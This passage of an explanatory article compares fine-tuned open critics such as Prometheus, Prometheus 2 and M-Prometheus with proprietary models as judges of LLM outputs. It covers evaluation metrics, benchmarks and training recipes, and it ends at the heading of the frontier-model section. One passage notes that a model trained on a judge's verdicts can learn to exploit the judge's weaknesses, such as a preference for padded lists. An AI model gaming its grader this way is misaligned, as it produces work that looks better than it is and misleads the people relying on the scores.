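# Fine-tuned open critics and frontier proprietary models as judges of LLM outputs

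## What an LLM judge does and how its verdicts are checked

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes replies to instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades the output of another model, called the generator, by giving it a score, a rank or a label. A judge that also writes feedback explaining its verdict is called a critic. The common name for this practice, LLM-as-a-judge, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace human raters of chatbots.

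Three kinds of model now judge LLM outputs. A fine-tuned critic is an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trained further on examples of judging. The Prometheus models, which began to appear in 2023, are examples. A frontier judge is one of the strongest proprietary models of its time, prompted to judge without extra training. An untuned open judge is a general open-weight model prompted in the same way. Researchers disagree about which kind works best, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure a judge's performance.

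### Why models grade models

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters and code by running it, but neither method works for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Writing such a post is one of the 80 tasks in MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote for their study. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words a response shares with a reference answer, so they fail good responses that use different words, as Kim, Suk and colleagues point out in *Prometheus 2* (2024). People can mark open-ended writing, but this takes time and money. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, 1,000 comparisons cost $300 from crowdworkers and $12 from a pool of prompted models.

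The most visible use of the verdicts is in benchmarks. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to score responses against detailed rubrics. Developers also use verdicts to filter training data, to pick the best of several candidate responses, and as the reward in training, where the model being trained (the policy) learns to produce whatever scores well. Safety researchers use judges too. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o use rubrics to grade whether responses complied with requests that a model ought to refuse, and then checked every example by hand. Safety audits of new models can use judges in the same way, usually with far less checking by hand.

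### The two formats

In direct assessment the judge scores one response on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues write it as a function:

f_direct: (i, r, a, e) → (v, s), where s is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

An LLM judge takes an instruction i, a response r, a reference answer a and a rubric e, which names a criterion and describes what earns each score. It returns written feedback v and a score s. A simpler version takes only i and r and returns only s. Earlier studies found that a judge's scores are closer to human scores when it has a reference answer, and also when it writes feedback before scoring. The rubric lets users set their own standard.

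In pairwise ranking the judge chooses the better of two responses to the same instruction:

f_pair: (i, r_m, r_n) → m or n

Here too, one can add a reference answer, a criterion and feedback. The feedback now compares the two responses, and the criterion has no score descriptions because the judge doesn't assign scores. Some judges may also declare a tie.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of why judges disagree, includes a case that illustrates both formats. A user writes "Remind me in 30 minutes to pick up milk". Response A explains that a language model has no concept of response time and offers help with setting an alarm. Response B cheerfully promises the reminder. A judge scoring B alone, on a rubric for honesty about what the assistant can do, might write that the assistant has no means of sending a reminder and give it a 1. On a rubric for directness, the same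 response could earn a 5. In the pairwise format, A is better on honesty but B is better on directness.

Cao and colleagues asked 21 models which response in this pair they preferred, without giving them a criterion. Ten preferred A and eleven preferred B. Yet all 21 found B more direct, and all 17 that gave a definite answer on which response better acknowledged its limits chose A. Seven human raters split three to four on overall preference and were also unanimous on both qualities.

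Comparing every pair of generators takes 15 comparisons per question for 6 generators and 190 for 20, whereas direct assessment takes one call per response. But scores on a scale can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues warn that scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. In their data, when both formats gave a clear preference, GPT-4's scores and pairwise choices agreed 97% of the time.

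### Correlation, accuracy and consistent accuracy

For direct assessment the usual test is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores x and the reference scores y:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The bars mark averages. A value of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation ignores a constant offset. If people give four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 although no scores match. The offset doesn't affect a ranking of generators, but a rule such as "discard everything below 3" would remove the response that people scored 3. Some studies also use Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank orders. PLawBench used both measures to choose its judge. Three legal experts graded each response in a sample of at least a tenth of the questions,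 and Gemini's scores correlated more closely with theirs than those of GPT-5.1 or Qwen3-Max did.

For pairwise ranking the simplest test is accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the judge picks the response marked as better. Accuracy has a hole in it, because many judges lean towards whichever response they read first (or second). Consistent accuracy closes the hole. The tester shows each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and credits the judge only if it picks the better response both times. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write it as

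Acc = (1/|P|) Σ 1[V(x) = V\*(x) and V(x̄) = V\*(x̄)]

where P is the set of pairs, x̄ is the pair x in reverse order, V is the judge's verdict, V\* is the correct one, and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

A judge given ten pairs of responses might be able to tell the two apart in four pairs and pick whichever is shown first in the other six.

| Pairs | Position of the better response at first showing | First showing | After the swap | Right in both orders |
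|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Either | Right | Right | Yes |
| 5–8 | First | Right | Wrong | No |
| 9–10 | Second | Wrong | Right | No |

A tester who ran only the first order would report 80% accuracy, while the swapped order gives 60%. Consistent accuracy, which counts only the pairs judged correctly in both orders, is 40%, equal to the share of pairs the judge could tell apart.

The chance level moves as well. A judge that tosses a coin at every showing gets 50% accuracy but only 25% consistent accuracy, and one that always picks the first response gets zero. A judge that follows some stable but irrelevant cue, length for example, can still reach about 50%. This matters for reading Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, who swap every pair, count contradictory verdicts as wrong, and then compare the results with a 50% line for random guessing. The line fits a judge that guesses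 once per pair and sticks to the guess. For one that guesses afresh each time it is too high. (Their scoring is also a little more lenient than the formula above, since a correct choice in one order plus a tie in the other counts as correct.)

Both kinds of accuracy count every pair equally, which Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* is misleading when the goal is a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each text has a hidden strength θ and text i beats text j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θi − θj)). The stronger text should win about 52% of the time when the gap in strength is 0.1, so a reversed verdict is close to noise, but it should win 95% of the time when the gap is 3, so a reversal is a real error. They simulated judges that all matched human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings got sharply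 worse as more of the errors occurred on pairs with large gaps.

Results with real models were similar. On 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading, Google's small Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in 22% of pairs when the order of the texts was swapped, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across six small models and two sets of texts, consistency on the widely separated pairs predicted ranking quality well, while the link between overall consistency and ranking quality was not statistically significant. Twelve data points from school texts are weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound for leaderboards.

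It is less reassuring for training, where the judge usually compares several responses from one generator, so nearly all the pairs are close in quality. For this reason, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built the harder half of their consistency test, SAGE, from a single model's answers.

### Agreement with whom?

Each of these measures requires a reference, for which researchers use human verdicts, another model's verdicts, or an answer known to be correct.

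Human raters disagree a good deal on questions of taste, even though they are the obvious choice to judge them. In AlpacaFarm, a single crowdworker matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. In MT-Bench, two raters, mostly graduate students, agreed on 63% of votes. Feng and colleagues cite these figures together as a reason to distrust human labels as a gold standard, but the two measure slightly different things. The MT-Bench figure counts ties as a third option, so raters choosing at random would agree 33% of the time. With ties left out, agreement rises to 81%, against a chance level of 50%.

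These rates limit how often a judge can agree with human raters. A judge that matches individual human votes two thirds of the time may already do as well as another person would. GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench raters on 66% of votes with ties included and 85% with ties excluded, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4's verdicts are close to the majority view. Raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 were also willing to change their choice in 34% of cases after reading its reasoning.

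Carelessness does not explain all of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues gave seven raters 23 response pairs, nearly all chosen because models had disagreed about them. The raters agreed on the better response only 62.1% of the time, but they agreed 92.3% of the time on particular qualities, such as which response was more specific. They mostly saw the same qualities but weighed them differently, and taking more care would not lead them to a single right answer.

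Using another model as the reference is cheap and supplies as many labels as anyone wants, but it measures how closely the judge imitates that model. On FLASK, a set of 2,000 responses scored by both people and models, Kim and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus correlated at 0.736 with GPT-4 and at 0.573 with the human raters. Two models can share tendencies that people don't have. This risk is greater when the judge was trained on the reference model's own verdicts, and greater still on an in-domain test, one drawn from the same source or procedure as the training data, where a high score may show only that the training worked.

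The third reference is an objectively correct answer. Tan and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then please the reader. If a model is asked for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than the true statement "1+1=2" because it attempts the question. They argue that on hard problems crowdworkers reverse this order and reward responses that look plausible or run longer. This reference only works for tasks with a checkable answer, such as writing a proof or a program, so it can't be used to judge a condolence letter.

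Changing the reference labels can change a judge's measured accuracy more than switching to most other judges would, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which labels were used. In Cao and colleagues' data, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, without adaptation, matched between 62.6% and 67.2% of human labels on four preference datasets. It matched 92.6% on RewardBench, an older test whose labels come from the benchmark itself.

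### RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

RewardBench 2, one of two benchmarks that recur in the literature on judges, has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the answer stays on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The ties prompts, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, have many right answers and test whether a judge rates all of them above the wrong ones.

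The source of the labels varies by type of item. Small programs check whether responses follow the precise instructions. For mathematics, Malik and colleagues took the most common answer among many attempts and then verified every item by hand. For the focus items, the bad responses answer deliberately rewritten prompts, so they miss the original question. For factuality, two language models had to agree that a response was accurate or inaccurate, and people spot-checked the results. The factuality items make up a quarter of the benchmark, so that share of its labels depends partly on the verdicts of other LLM judges.

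JudgeBench is smaller and narrower, with 350 pairs of responses (154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding) built from existing questions with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and Tan and colleagues kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They then paired a correct response with an incorrect one. A second model helped remove responses that had failed only because of their formatting. Because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, style gives a judge little help in picking the correct one.

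JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 were hard when they appeared, but the best judges now score high on both. Cao and colleagues measured Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, at 93.5% on held-out pairs from JudgeBench and 94.4% on pairs from RewardBench 2. They used pairs instead of RewardBench 2's usual sets of four, so guessing would score 50%. Scores from 2024 and early 2025 are therefore out of date as a measure of the best current judges.

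### What makes a model suitable as a judge

Accuracy matters most, measured in whatever way fits the use. A judge that works with custom criteria must also respond to the rubric, but models already weight some qualities above others. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights from overall choices each judge made without a rubric, and found that Gemma-3-27B puts empathy above correctness. A rubric for a medical or legal task has to override that preference. Consistency comes next, which means the judge gives the same verdict when the order of the responses changes or the test is repeated. Inconsistency matters most for pairs that clearly differ.

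A judge should also be hard to game. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. A benchmark can still be useful despite some weakness of this kind if nobody exploits it, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to exploit it without anyone intending that.

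Useful feedback lets a person see why a response lost and check whether the reason is sound, which a score alone does not. Price limits how much judging anyone can do, and careful protocols raise the cost. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and Cao and colleagues needed 182.7 million calls to compare 50,013 pairs quality by quality.

Benchmark scores from different years are comparable only if the judge has stayed the same, which favours a model whose weights the user can keep. But the models being judged improve over time, and a judge trained on older models' responses may grade newer responses less accurately.

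## The case for a fine-tuned open critic: how Prometheus was built and tested

In 2023 GPT-4 was the standard judge of open-ended text. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) objected to relying on it for three reasons. GPT-4 was closed, so outsiders couldn't study or improve how it judged, and academic work depended on an evaluator controlled by a for-profit company. OpenAI could change the model at any time, which made results hard to reproduce. It was also expensive, since grading four kinds of model at four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. Some developers also did not want to send a new model's outputs to OpenAI.

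Unlike the open models of the day, GPT-4 could judge responses against a custom rubric, such as whether a response is playful or sensitive to cultural differences. Most earlier prompts had asked only which response was better overall. Llama-2-Chat 70B, the largest open model that Kim and colleagues tried, was not good enough at applying custom rubrics. They tried to train an open model with 13 billion parameters to do this, so that users could run it on their own hardware. How far they succeeded depends heavily on the test, and all the models involved, including GPT-4, are now far behind the best.

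### The Feedback Collection

The training data for Prometheus, called the Feedback Collection, consists of 100,000 graded responses. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of it, in stages.

Kim and colleagues first wrote 50 rubrics by hand. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time, picked at random, and asked it to invent a new one. They also had it paraphrase the new rubrics so the critic would learn to handle different wordings. Ten rounds of this produced 1,000 rubrics.

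GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, 20,000 in total, because a rubric about whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss can't be used to grade a maths problem. Each instruction came with a reference answer that deserved a 5. GPT-4 also wrote five responses to every instruction, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 responses, 20,000 at each score. When Kim and colleagues had tried generating everything in a single step, the responses for different scores were much alike.

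An item from Feedback Bench, a test set made by the same procedure, shows the format. The rubric measures whether a non-expert could understand the response. A response full of jargon gets a 1, one that is somewhat clear but still challenging gets a 3, and one that needs no jargon gets a 5. The instruction is to explain photosynthesis to a middle school student, and the reference answer compares plants to little chefs who need ingredients. The response to be judged has the facts right but includes phrases such as "biochemical reaction" and the chemical formula for glucose. Prometheus and GPT-4 both gave it a 3 and listed the difficult terms in their feedback.

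Kim and colleagues tried to keep irrelevant clues out of the data. They included equal numbers of responses at every score, so the critic could not do well by favouring one score. They also told GPT-4 to write as many sentences as the reference answer had, so that higher-scoring responses would not simply be longer. Most responses are about 200 tokens (word fragments) long, whatever their score.

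Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score and asked for a response that would earn it, whereas in ordinary grading the judge scores a response that already exists. Each label is therefore the score GPT-4 was asked to match, so a response meant to earn a 2 is recorded as a 2 even if it deserves a 3. Such mismatches were probably common, since GPT-4's own scores for the finished responses in Feedback Bench correlated at only 0.74 with the target scores. GPT-4's deliberately poor responses may also lack the mistakes that weaker models make when asked for good ones, and those are the mistakes a judge usually has to catch.

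### Feedback before the score

Kim and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce example outputs. The inputs i, r, a and e are those of direct assessment, and the output is the feedback v, then a fixed marker, then the score s. Since the model writes from left to right, the probability it gives to a whole output splits into two factors:

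p(v, s | i, r, a, e) = p(v | i, r, a, e) · p(s | v, i, r, a, e)

Training raises this product across the 100,000 examples. In the second factor, the score depends on both the input and the feedback, so the model writes its criticisms before it picks a score. If it picked the score first, it could only use the feedback to justify that score.

Training also made Prometheus give its scores in a format that a program could read. The untuned Llama-2-Chat models often failed to do this, so Kim and colleagues had to search their outputs for phrases like "4 out of 5".

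### The headline result

The best-known figure for Prometheus, a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, comes from a small test of 45 instances. Kim and colleagues drew these at random from Feedback Bench, MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench (a set of 80 chat questions), excluding any that involved coding or maths. Each instance had its own rubric and a reference answer, and nine people, in three groups, scored the responses. GPT-4's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.882 and GPT-3.5's at 0.392.

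The difference between Prometheus and GPT-4 is too small to show that either is better. With 45 independent instances, the 95% confidence interval around Prometheus's correlation of 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, and GPT-4's result falls well within it. Kim and colleagues describe the two as on par. They also concede that GPT-4 would be hard to beat in coding and maths, which they excluded.

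A bigger worry is that the 45 instances may have been unusually easy to agree on. Two judges that both correlate closely with the same human scores must also correlate with each other. If their correlations with the human scores are a and b, their correlation with each other cannot be lower than

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With 0.897 and 0.882, the lower bound is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58. If both figures use the same human scores, Prometheus and GPT-4 must therefore have correlated at 0.58 or more on these instances. Across all of Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, they correlated at only 0.47. The missing maths and coding questions may explain some of the difference. The Feedback Bench instances may explain more, because GPT-4 wrote those responses to range from very bad to very good, and a wide spread of quality raises correlations.

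A larger comparison with human raters gave quite different results. When Kim and colleagues tested the 13B Prometheus on FLASK in 2024, its correlation with the human scores was 0.449. A newer version of GPT-4 reached 0.679, and GPT-3.5, which had trailed badly on the 45 instances, reached 0.450. FLASK's 12 broad rubrics suit Prometheus less well than a rubric written for each question, but its 2,000 responses are still better evidence than the 45 instances.

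### Agreement with GPT-4, inside and outside the training distribution

In the 2023 study, Kim and colleagues also measured how closely each judge reproduced GPT-4's scores. For Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK, the reference scores came from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so that version's row in the table below shows how closely it matched its own scores when it graded the same responses again. For Feedback Bench, the reference scores are the target scores GPT-4 was given when it wrote the responses.

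| Judge | Feedback Bench (new rubrics) | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, untuned | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B, untuned | 0.558 | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, trained on FLASK's 12 rubrics | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
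| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Fine-tuning improved the 13B Prometheus over its base model on every test set, usually by a wide margin, and the tuned model also beat an untuned model five times its size. But it remained far from GPT-4 on the three outside sets. On Vicuna Bench, its scores had a correlation of 0.466 with GPT-4's, while GPT-4's correlation with itself was 0.925.

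On Feedback Bench, by contrast, Prometheus scored 0.860 and GPT-4 only 0.743, even though the reference scores came from GPT-4. Prometheus had been trained on 100,000 responses that GPT-4 wrote to fit a given score, each labelled with that score, so it had learned what GPT-4's responses look like at each score level. GPT-4 graded the responses without this training. Kim and colleagues call the outcome natural for a model trained on this kind of data. Feedback Bench is an in-domain test for Prometheus because, although the rubrics were new, the instructions, the responses and the way of making them were all familiar.

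The drop from 0.860 to 0.466 gives some idea of how much depended on that familiarity. Kim and colleagues note that instructions in the Feedback Collection are long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for a new approach to congestion and pollution, while the outside sets have short questions, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics.

The model trained on FLASK's 12 rubrics fits this account. It beat Prometheus on held-out FLASK items (0.517 against 0.467) but did much worse on Vicuna Bench. Kim and colleagues conclude that training directly on the target data may be the best way to get a critic for one task. Such a critic might well suit a team that grades the same kind of output every day, but it would be a poor choice for someone whose questions keep changing.

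The two GPT-4 rows are also relevant to the complaint about version changes. On Vicuna Bench, the March version's agreement with the June version was 0.833, while the June version's agreement with itself was 0.925. Three months of updates had therefore changed the scores by more than the ordinary variation between runs, though the March version was still far closer to the June version than any open model was.

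### Choosing between two responses

Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus only for direct assessment, but they also tested it on pairs of responses. It scored each response separately, without a reference answer, and the response with the higher score counted as its choice. If the scores tied, it scored both again until the scores differed. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs that tests for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the 13B Prometheus chose the response people preferred 79.2% of the time, compared with 88.7% for GPT-4.

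Prometheus 13B judged 175 pairs correctly, compared with 196 for GPT-4 and 174 for GPT-3.5. The untuned Llama-2-Chat 13B got 163 right, so fine-tuning added 12 correct judgments. The smaller Prometheus 7B got 177, two more than the 13B, which suggests that differences of a few pairs are noise. With ties included, Prometheus 13B agreed with 57.7% of human votes in MT-Bench, and GPT-4 agreed with 63.9%.

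Kim and colleagues did not present this as a fair comparison, since Prometheus had not been trained on pairs. They were more interested in whether it could serve as a reward model, a model whose scores are used to train another model. On both tests, it outperformed two existing reward models trained for ranking, the better of which scored 76.0% on HHH Alignment. They left training a model with Prometheus's scores to future work.

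### What happens without the reference answer

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, Kim and colleagues trained versions of the 7B critic with one ingredient missing.

| Version of the 7B critic | Feedback Bench (new rubrics) | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback, only a score | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

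The reference answer mattered most on both sets. It lets the critic compare two texts instead of first working out what a good answer would be, which a 7B model often can't do. On Vicuna Bench's unfamiliar questions, the rubric made a larger difference than the written feedback, perhaps because the critic could no longer infer the criterion from the kind of instruction.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with Prometheus 2, the successor model. On FLASK, without the reference answer, the larger Prometheus 2's correlation with human scores fell from 0.555 to 0.411, while GPT-4's fell only from 0.679 to 0.616. On BiGGen Bench, another set with 2,840 human scores, a reference answer raised Prometheus 2's correlation from 0.424 to 0.472 but made almost no difference to that of Mixtral-8x7B, the untuned model they had started from (0.320 and 0.322). Training on examples with reference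 answers seems to make a critic better at using them but also more dependent on them.

Prometheus's reliance on reference answers weakens the claim to independence from proprietary models. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench tests, and anyone who uses Prometheus on new instructions needs excellent answers too, for which a frontier model is the obvious source. However, one reference answer can be used to judge every model's response to the same instruction, and vendor updates can't change a saved answer. Supplying references is therefore a small burden for a fixed benchmark but a much larger one for judging live conversations, where every instruction is new.

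### Which feedback people preferred

Three raters compared feedback from Prometheus and GPT-4 on the 45 instances and preferred Prometheus's 58.6% of the time. A different group compared Prometheus with GPT-3.5 and preferred Prometheus's feedback 79.6% of the time. Each figure is based on at most 135 comparisons, so the lead over GPT-4 is uncertain.

The raters rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general or abstract, and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. In one case, the response had to explain why someone might shop at a small local business despite higher prices, and it was graded on whether it gave a balanced view. It listed six reasons. Both judges gave it a 4, but Prometheus's feedback criticized it for not going deeply enough into how local shops help the local economy, which the raters thought was overly critical. Kim and colleagues suspect that training a model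 only to evaluate makes it look for faults. That could help in finding a model's weaknesses, but it could also make fair scoring harder.

In another of the paper's examples, Prometheus gave specific feedback that was wrong. A man faces a pole just after sunrise, its shadow falls exactly to his right, and the task is to say which way he is facing. The shadow points west, so he must be facing south, but the response being judged said east. GPT-4 gave it a score of 3 and stated the right answer in its feedback, which the raters marked as too abstract. Prometheus gave it a score of 1 and criticised the reasoning at length, but said that the man was facing west. A score of 1 may well be fairer than a 3 for a wrong answer, but a student who learned from Prometheus's feedback would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

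With code, Prometheus could err in the opposite direction. One response contained a C++ program meant to count how often a given word appears in a file. The program read each word into the variable that held the search word, then compared that variable with itself, so it counted every word. GPT-4 spotted the bug and gave the response a 3, while Prometheus called the program correct and efficient and gave it a 5. A critic that Kim and colleagues trained from Code-Llama, an open model specialised in programming, also gave a 3, although its feedback missed the bug too. The headline test had no coding questions, so errors like this could not lower the 0.897.

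### Prometheus 2 and the Preference Collection

The open critics of 2023 gave scores that still did not closely match human scores, and most could handle only direct assessment or only pairwise ranking. Kim and colleagues built Prometheus 2 to address these weaknesses. It handles both formats and is based on two of Mistral's stronger open models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They presented it at the EMNLP conference in November 2024.

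The pairwise training data came from the Feedback Collection, which has five scored responses for each instruction. These make ten possible pairs per instruction, and the response with the higher score in each pair counted as better. The 20,000 instructions yielded 200,000 pairs, called the Preference Collection, with the better response placed first in half of them. The old feedback discussed each response on its own, so GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two. Five annotators checked a sample of 200 and found that the new feedback fitted the verdict in 99.5% of cases. They preferred it to the two old comments placed side by side 88% of the time. Errors in the original scores can carry over to the pairs, but a pair made from a 1 and a 5 is much less likely to be ranked wrongly than a pair made from a 3 and a 4.

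### Merging two critics

The obvious way to teach both formats is joint training, which mixes the two datasets in one run. Kim and colleagues instead trained two separate critics from the same base model, one on each dataset, and then averaged their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves:

θ_final = α · θ_d + (1 − α) · θ_p

Here θ_d stands for the weights of the direct assessment critic, θ_p for those of the pairwise critic, and α for the share that goes to the first. If a particular weight is 0.20 in one critic and 0.10 in the other, then α = 0.5 gives 0.15. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than either of the originals. (For the main results they used a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly drops some of each critic's changes from the base model and scales up the rest before combining them. On the 7B model it was only slightly better than the plain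 average.)

The table gives the results for the larger model. The direct assessment column shows the mean correlation with GPT-4 over Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK. The pairwise column shows the mean accuracy against human choices on HHH Alignment, MT-Bench and Auto-J Eval.

| Training given to Mixtral-8x7B | Direct assessment | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None, only prompted | 0.541 | 74.6% |
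| Direct assessment only | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairwise ranking only | – | 75.4% |
| Both, trained jointly | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Both, trained separately and merged | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training did slightly worse than training on one format alone, so the two tasks interfered with each other. Training on direct assessment alone lowered pairwise accuracy by ten points. Merging beat every alternative in both formats and was the only method that improved pairwise accuracy by more than a point over the untuned model.

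A little algebra suggests why averaging need not dilute both skills. Write each critic as the base model θ_0 plus the changes that training made, δ_d for one and δ_p for the other. Then

θ_final = θ_0 + α · δ_d + (1 − α) · δ_p

Averaging the two critics keeps the base model and any change they share at full strength, but shrinks changes that only one critic has. If the shared changes carry a general skill at judging and the others are partly accidents of training, the average could be better than either critic.

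If merging helped only by cancelling out random errors, as in ordinary ensembling, then merging two critics trained on the same format should help too. Kim and colleagues tested this on the 7B model by training pairs of critics that differed only in their random seed. Merging two direct assessment critics gave a mean correlation of 0.517, compared with 0.539 for a single one. Merging two pairwise critics gave 72.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a single one. Merging one of each gave a correlation of 0.624 and an accuracy of 73.5%, so the benefit came from combining the two formats.

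Why two formats help is still unclear. Kim and colleagues guess that the tasks are similar enough that the weights learned for each can be combined, but different enough to interfere in joint training. They also varied α and found that direct assessment was best at 0.5 and pairwise ranking at 0.3. They infer that pairwise training helps direct assessment more than the reverse.

The evidence is weaker for the small model than for the large one. The merged 7B critic beat the purely pairwise one by less than a point on average, and on HHH Alignment it scored 74.7%, well below the 80.1% of joint training. The GPT-4 version that supplied the reference scores for direct assessment also wrote the feedback in the Preference Collection, so some of the direct assessment gain from adding pairwise data may come from sounding more like that version. This does not affect the comparison with joint training,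 which used the same data, or the pairwise results, which are based on human choices.

### How close Prometheus 2 came

On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 model's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human scores, slightly below Claude 3 Opus at 0.573 and further below GPT-4 at 0.679. The 7B version reached 0.545. The first Prometheus had reached 0.449, so the larger model closed a little under half of the gap to GPT-4.

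Part of that progress came from better base models. Without any training as a judge, Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.420 on FLASK, almost as high as the first Prometheus. It agreed with GPT-4 more closely than Prometheus did on Vicuna Bench (0.566 against 0.492) and MT-Bench (0.551 against 0.404). Training still improved the new base model considerably, but a general open model had overtaken Prometheus on two of the three tests within about a year of its release, which suggests that a critic's lead over untuned models can be short-lived.

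In pairwise ranking, the larger Prometheus 2 model scored 85.5% on HHH Alignment to GPT-4's 91.0%, 72.0% on MT-Bench without ties to GPT-4's 79.9%, and 80.0% on Auto-J Eval to GPT-4's 83.1%. As before, the Prometheus model beat GPT-4 only on the in-domain test, here Preference Bench, by 90.7% to 85.5%. On MT-Bench, it beat untuned Mixtral by half a percentage point.

Prometheus 2 had a more solid advantage in switching between comparing responses and scoring them individually. Kim and colleagues had each judge separately score the two responses in each Auto-J Eval pair. The larger Prometheus 2 gave the preferred response the higher score 66.5% of the time, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4, although GPT-4 was better at comparing the responses directly. Equal scores counted as misses, which may have hurt a judge that gave many responses the same score. Such ties are still a defect for anyone who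 needs scores that separate good responses from slightly better ones.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Prometheus 2 can give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between A and B, but cannot reliably score from 1 to 10, rank five responses at once or work through a checklist. A proprietary model can do any of these if the prompt describes the task well. They see this as a trade-off, because an open model needed training to judge well at all, but lost the flexibility to use other formats when it was trained in one or two.

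The Prometheus 2 licence allows commercial use of the models. The Preference Collection, which was used to train them, falls under OpenAI's terms for generated data, and Kim and colleagues intend it for research.

### M-Prometheus

The Prometheus training data was in English. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extended the recipe to French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the new examples because it was more fluent than GPT-4 in these languages. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models at 3B, 7B and 14B parameters. Half of the new instructions had no reference answer, so that the critic would learn to judge without one. They also added 80,000 graded translations.

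Fine-tuning helped most on the most unusual tasks. On translations of literary texts, the 14B critic's rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.479, against 0.311 for untuned Qwen2.5-14B and 0.394 for GPT-4o. On MM-Eval, a multilingual test with items written mostly by native speakers, the critic scored 77.3%, ahead of Qwen's 68.2% and GPT-4o's 71.9%. On RewardBench, which is in English, fine-tuning lowered the score slightly, from 82.4% to 79.7%, while GPT-4o scored 86.0%. The 3B critic, unlike the 14B, improved on its base model on all these tests, and Pombal and colleagues think this contrast hints that fine-tuning helps less as models grow.

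They also fine-tuned several base models on the Prometheus 2 data, using joint training for simplicity. On a translated version of RewardBench, the Mistral-7B critic scored 64.5% and the Qwen2.5-7B critic scored 78.2%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.0% without fine-tuning, so nearly all of the improvement on this test came from the choice of base model. Training data written directly in each language mostly worked better than translations of the English data.

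Researchers still use these critics. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating AI tutors, uses Prometheus 2 as its main open judge and GPT-5 as the closed alternative. *BoRP* (2026), which proposes a different way of scoring LLM outputs, uses M-Prometheus 14B as the specialised judge in its comparison, partly because the model supports Chinese. The rubrics first had to be adapted to the Prometheus template, which has one description for each score from 1 to 5.

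## The case for a frontier model as judge

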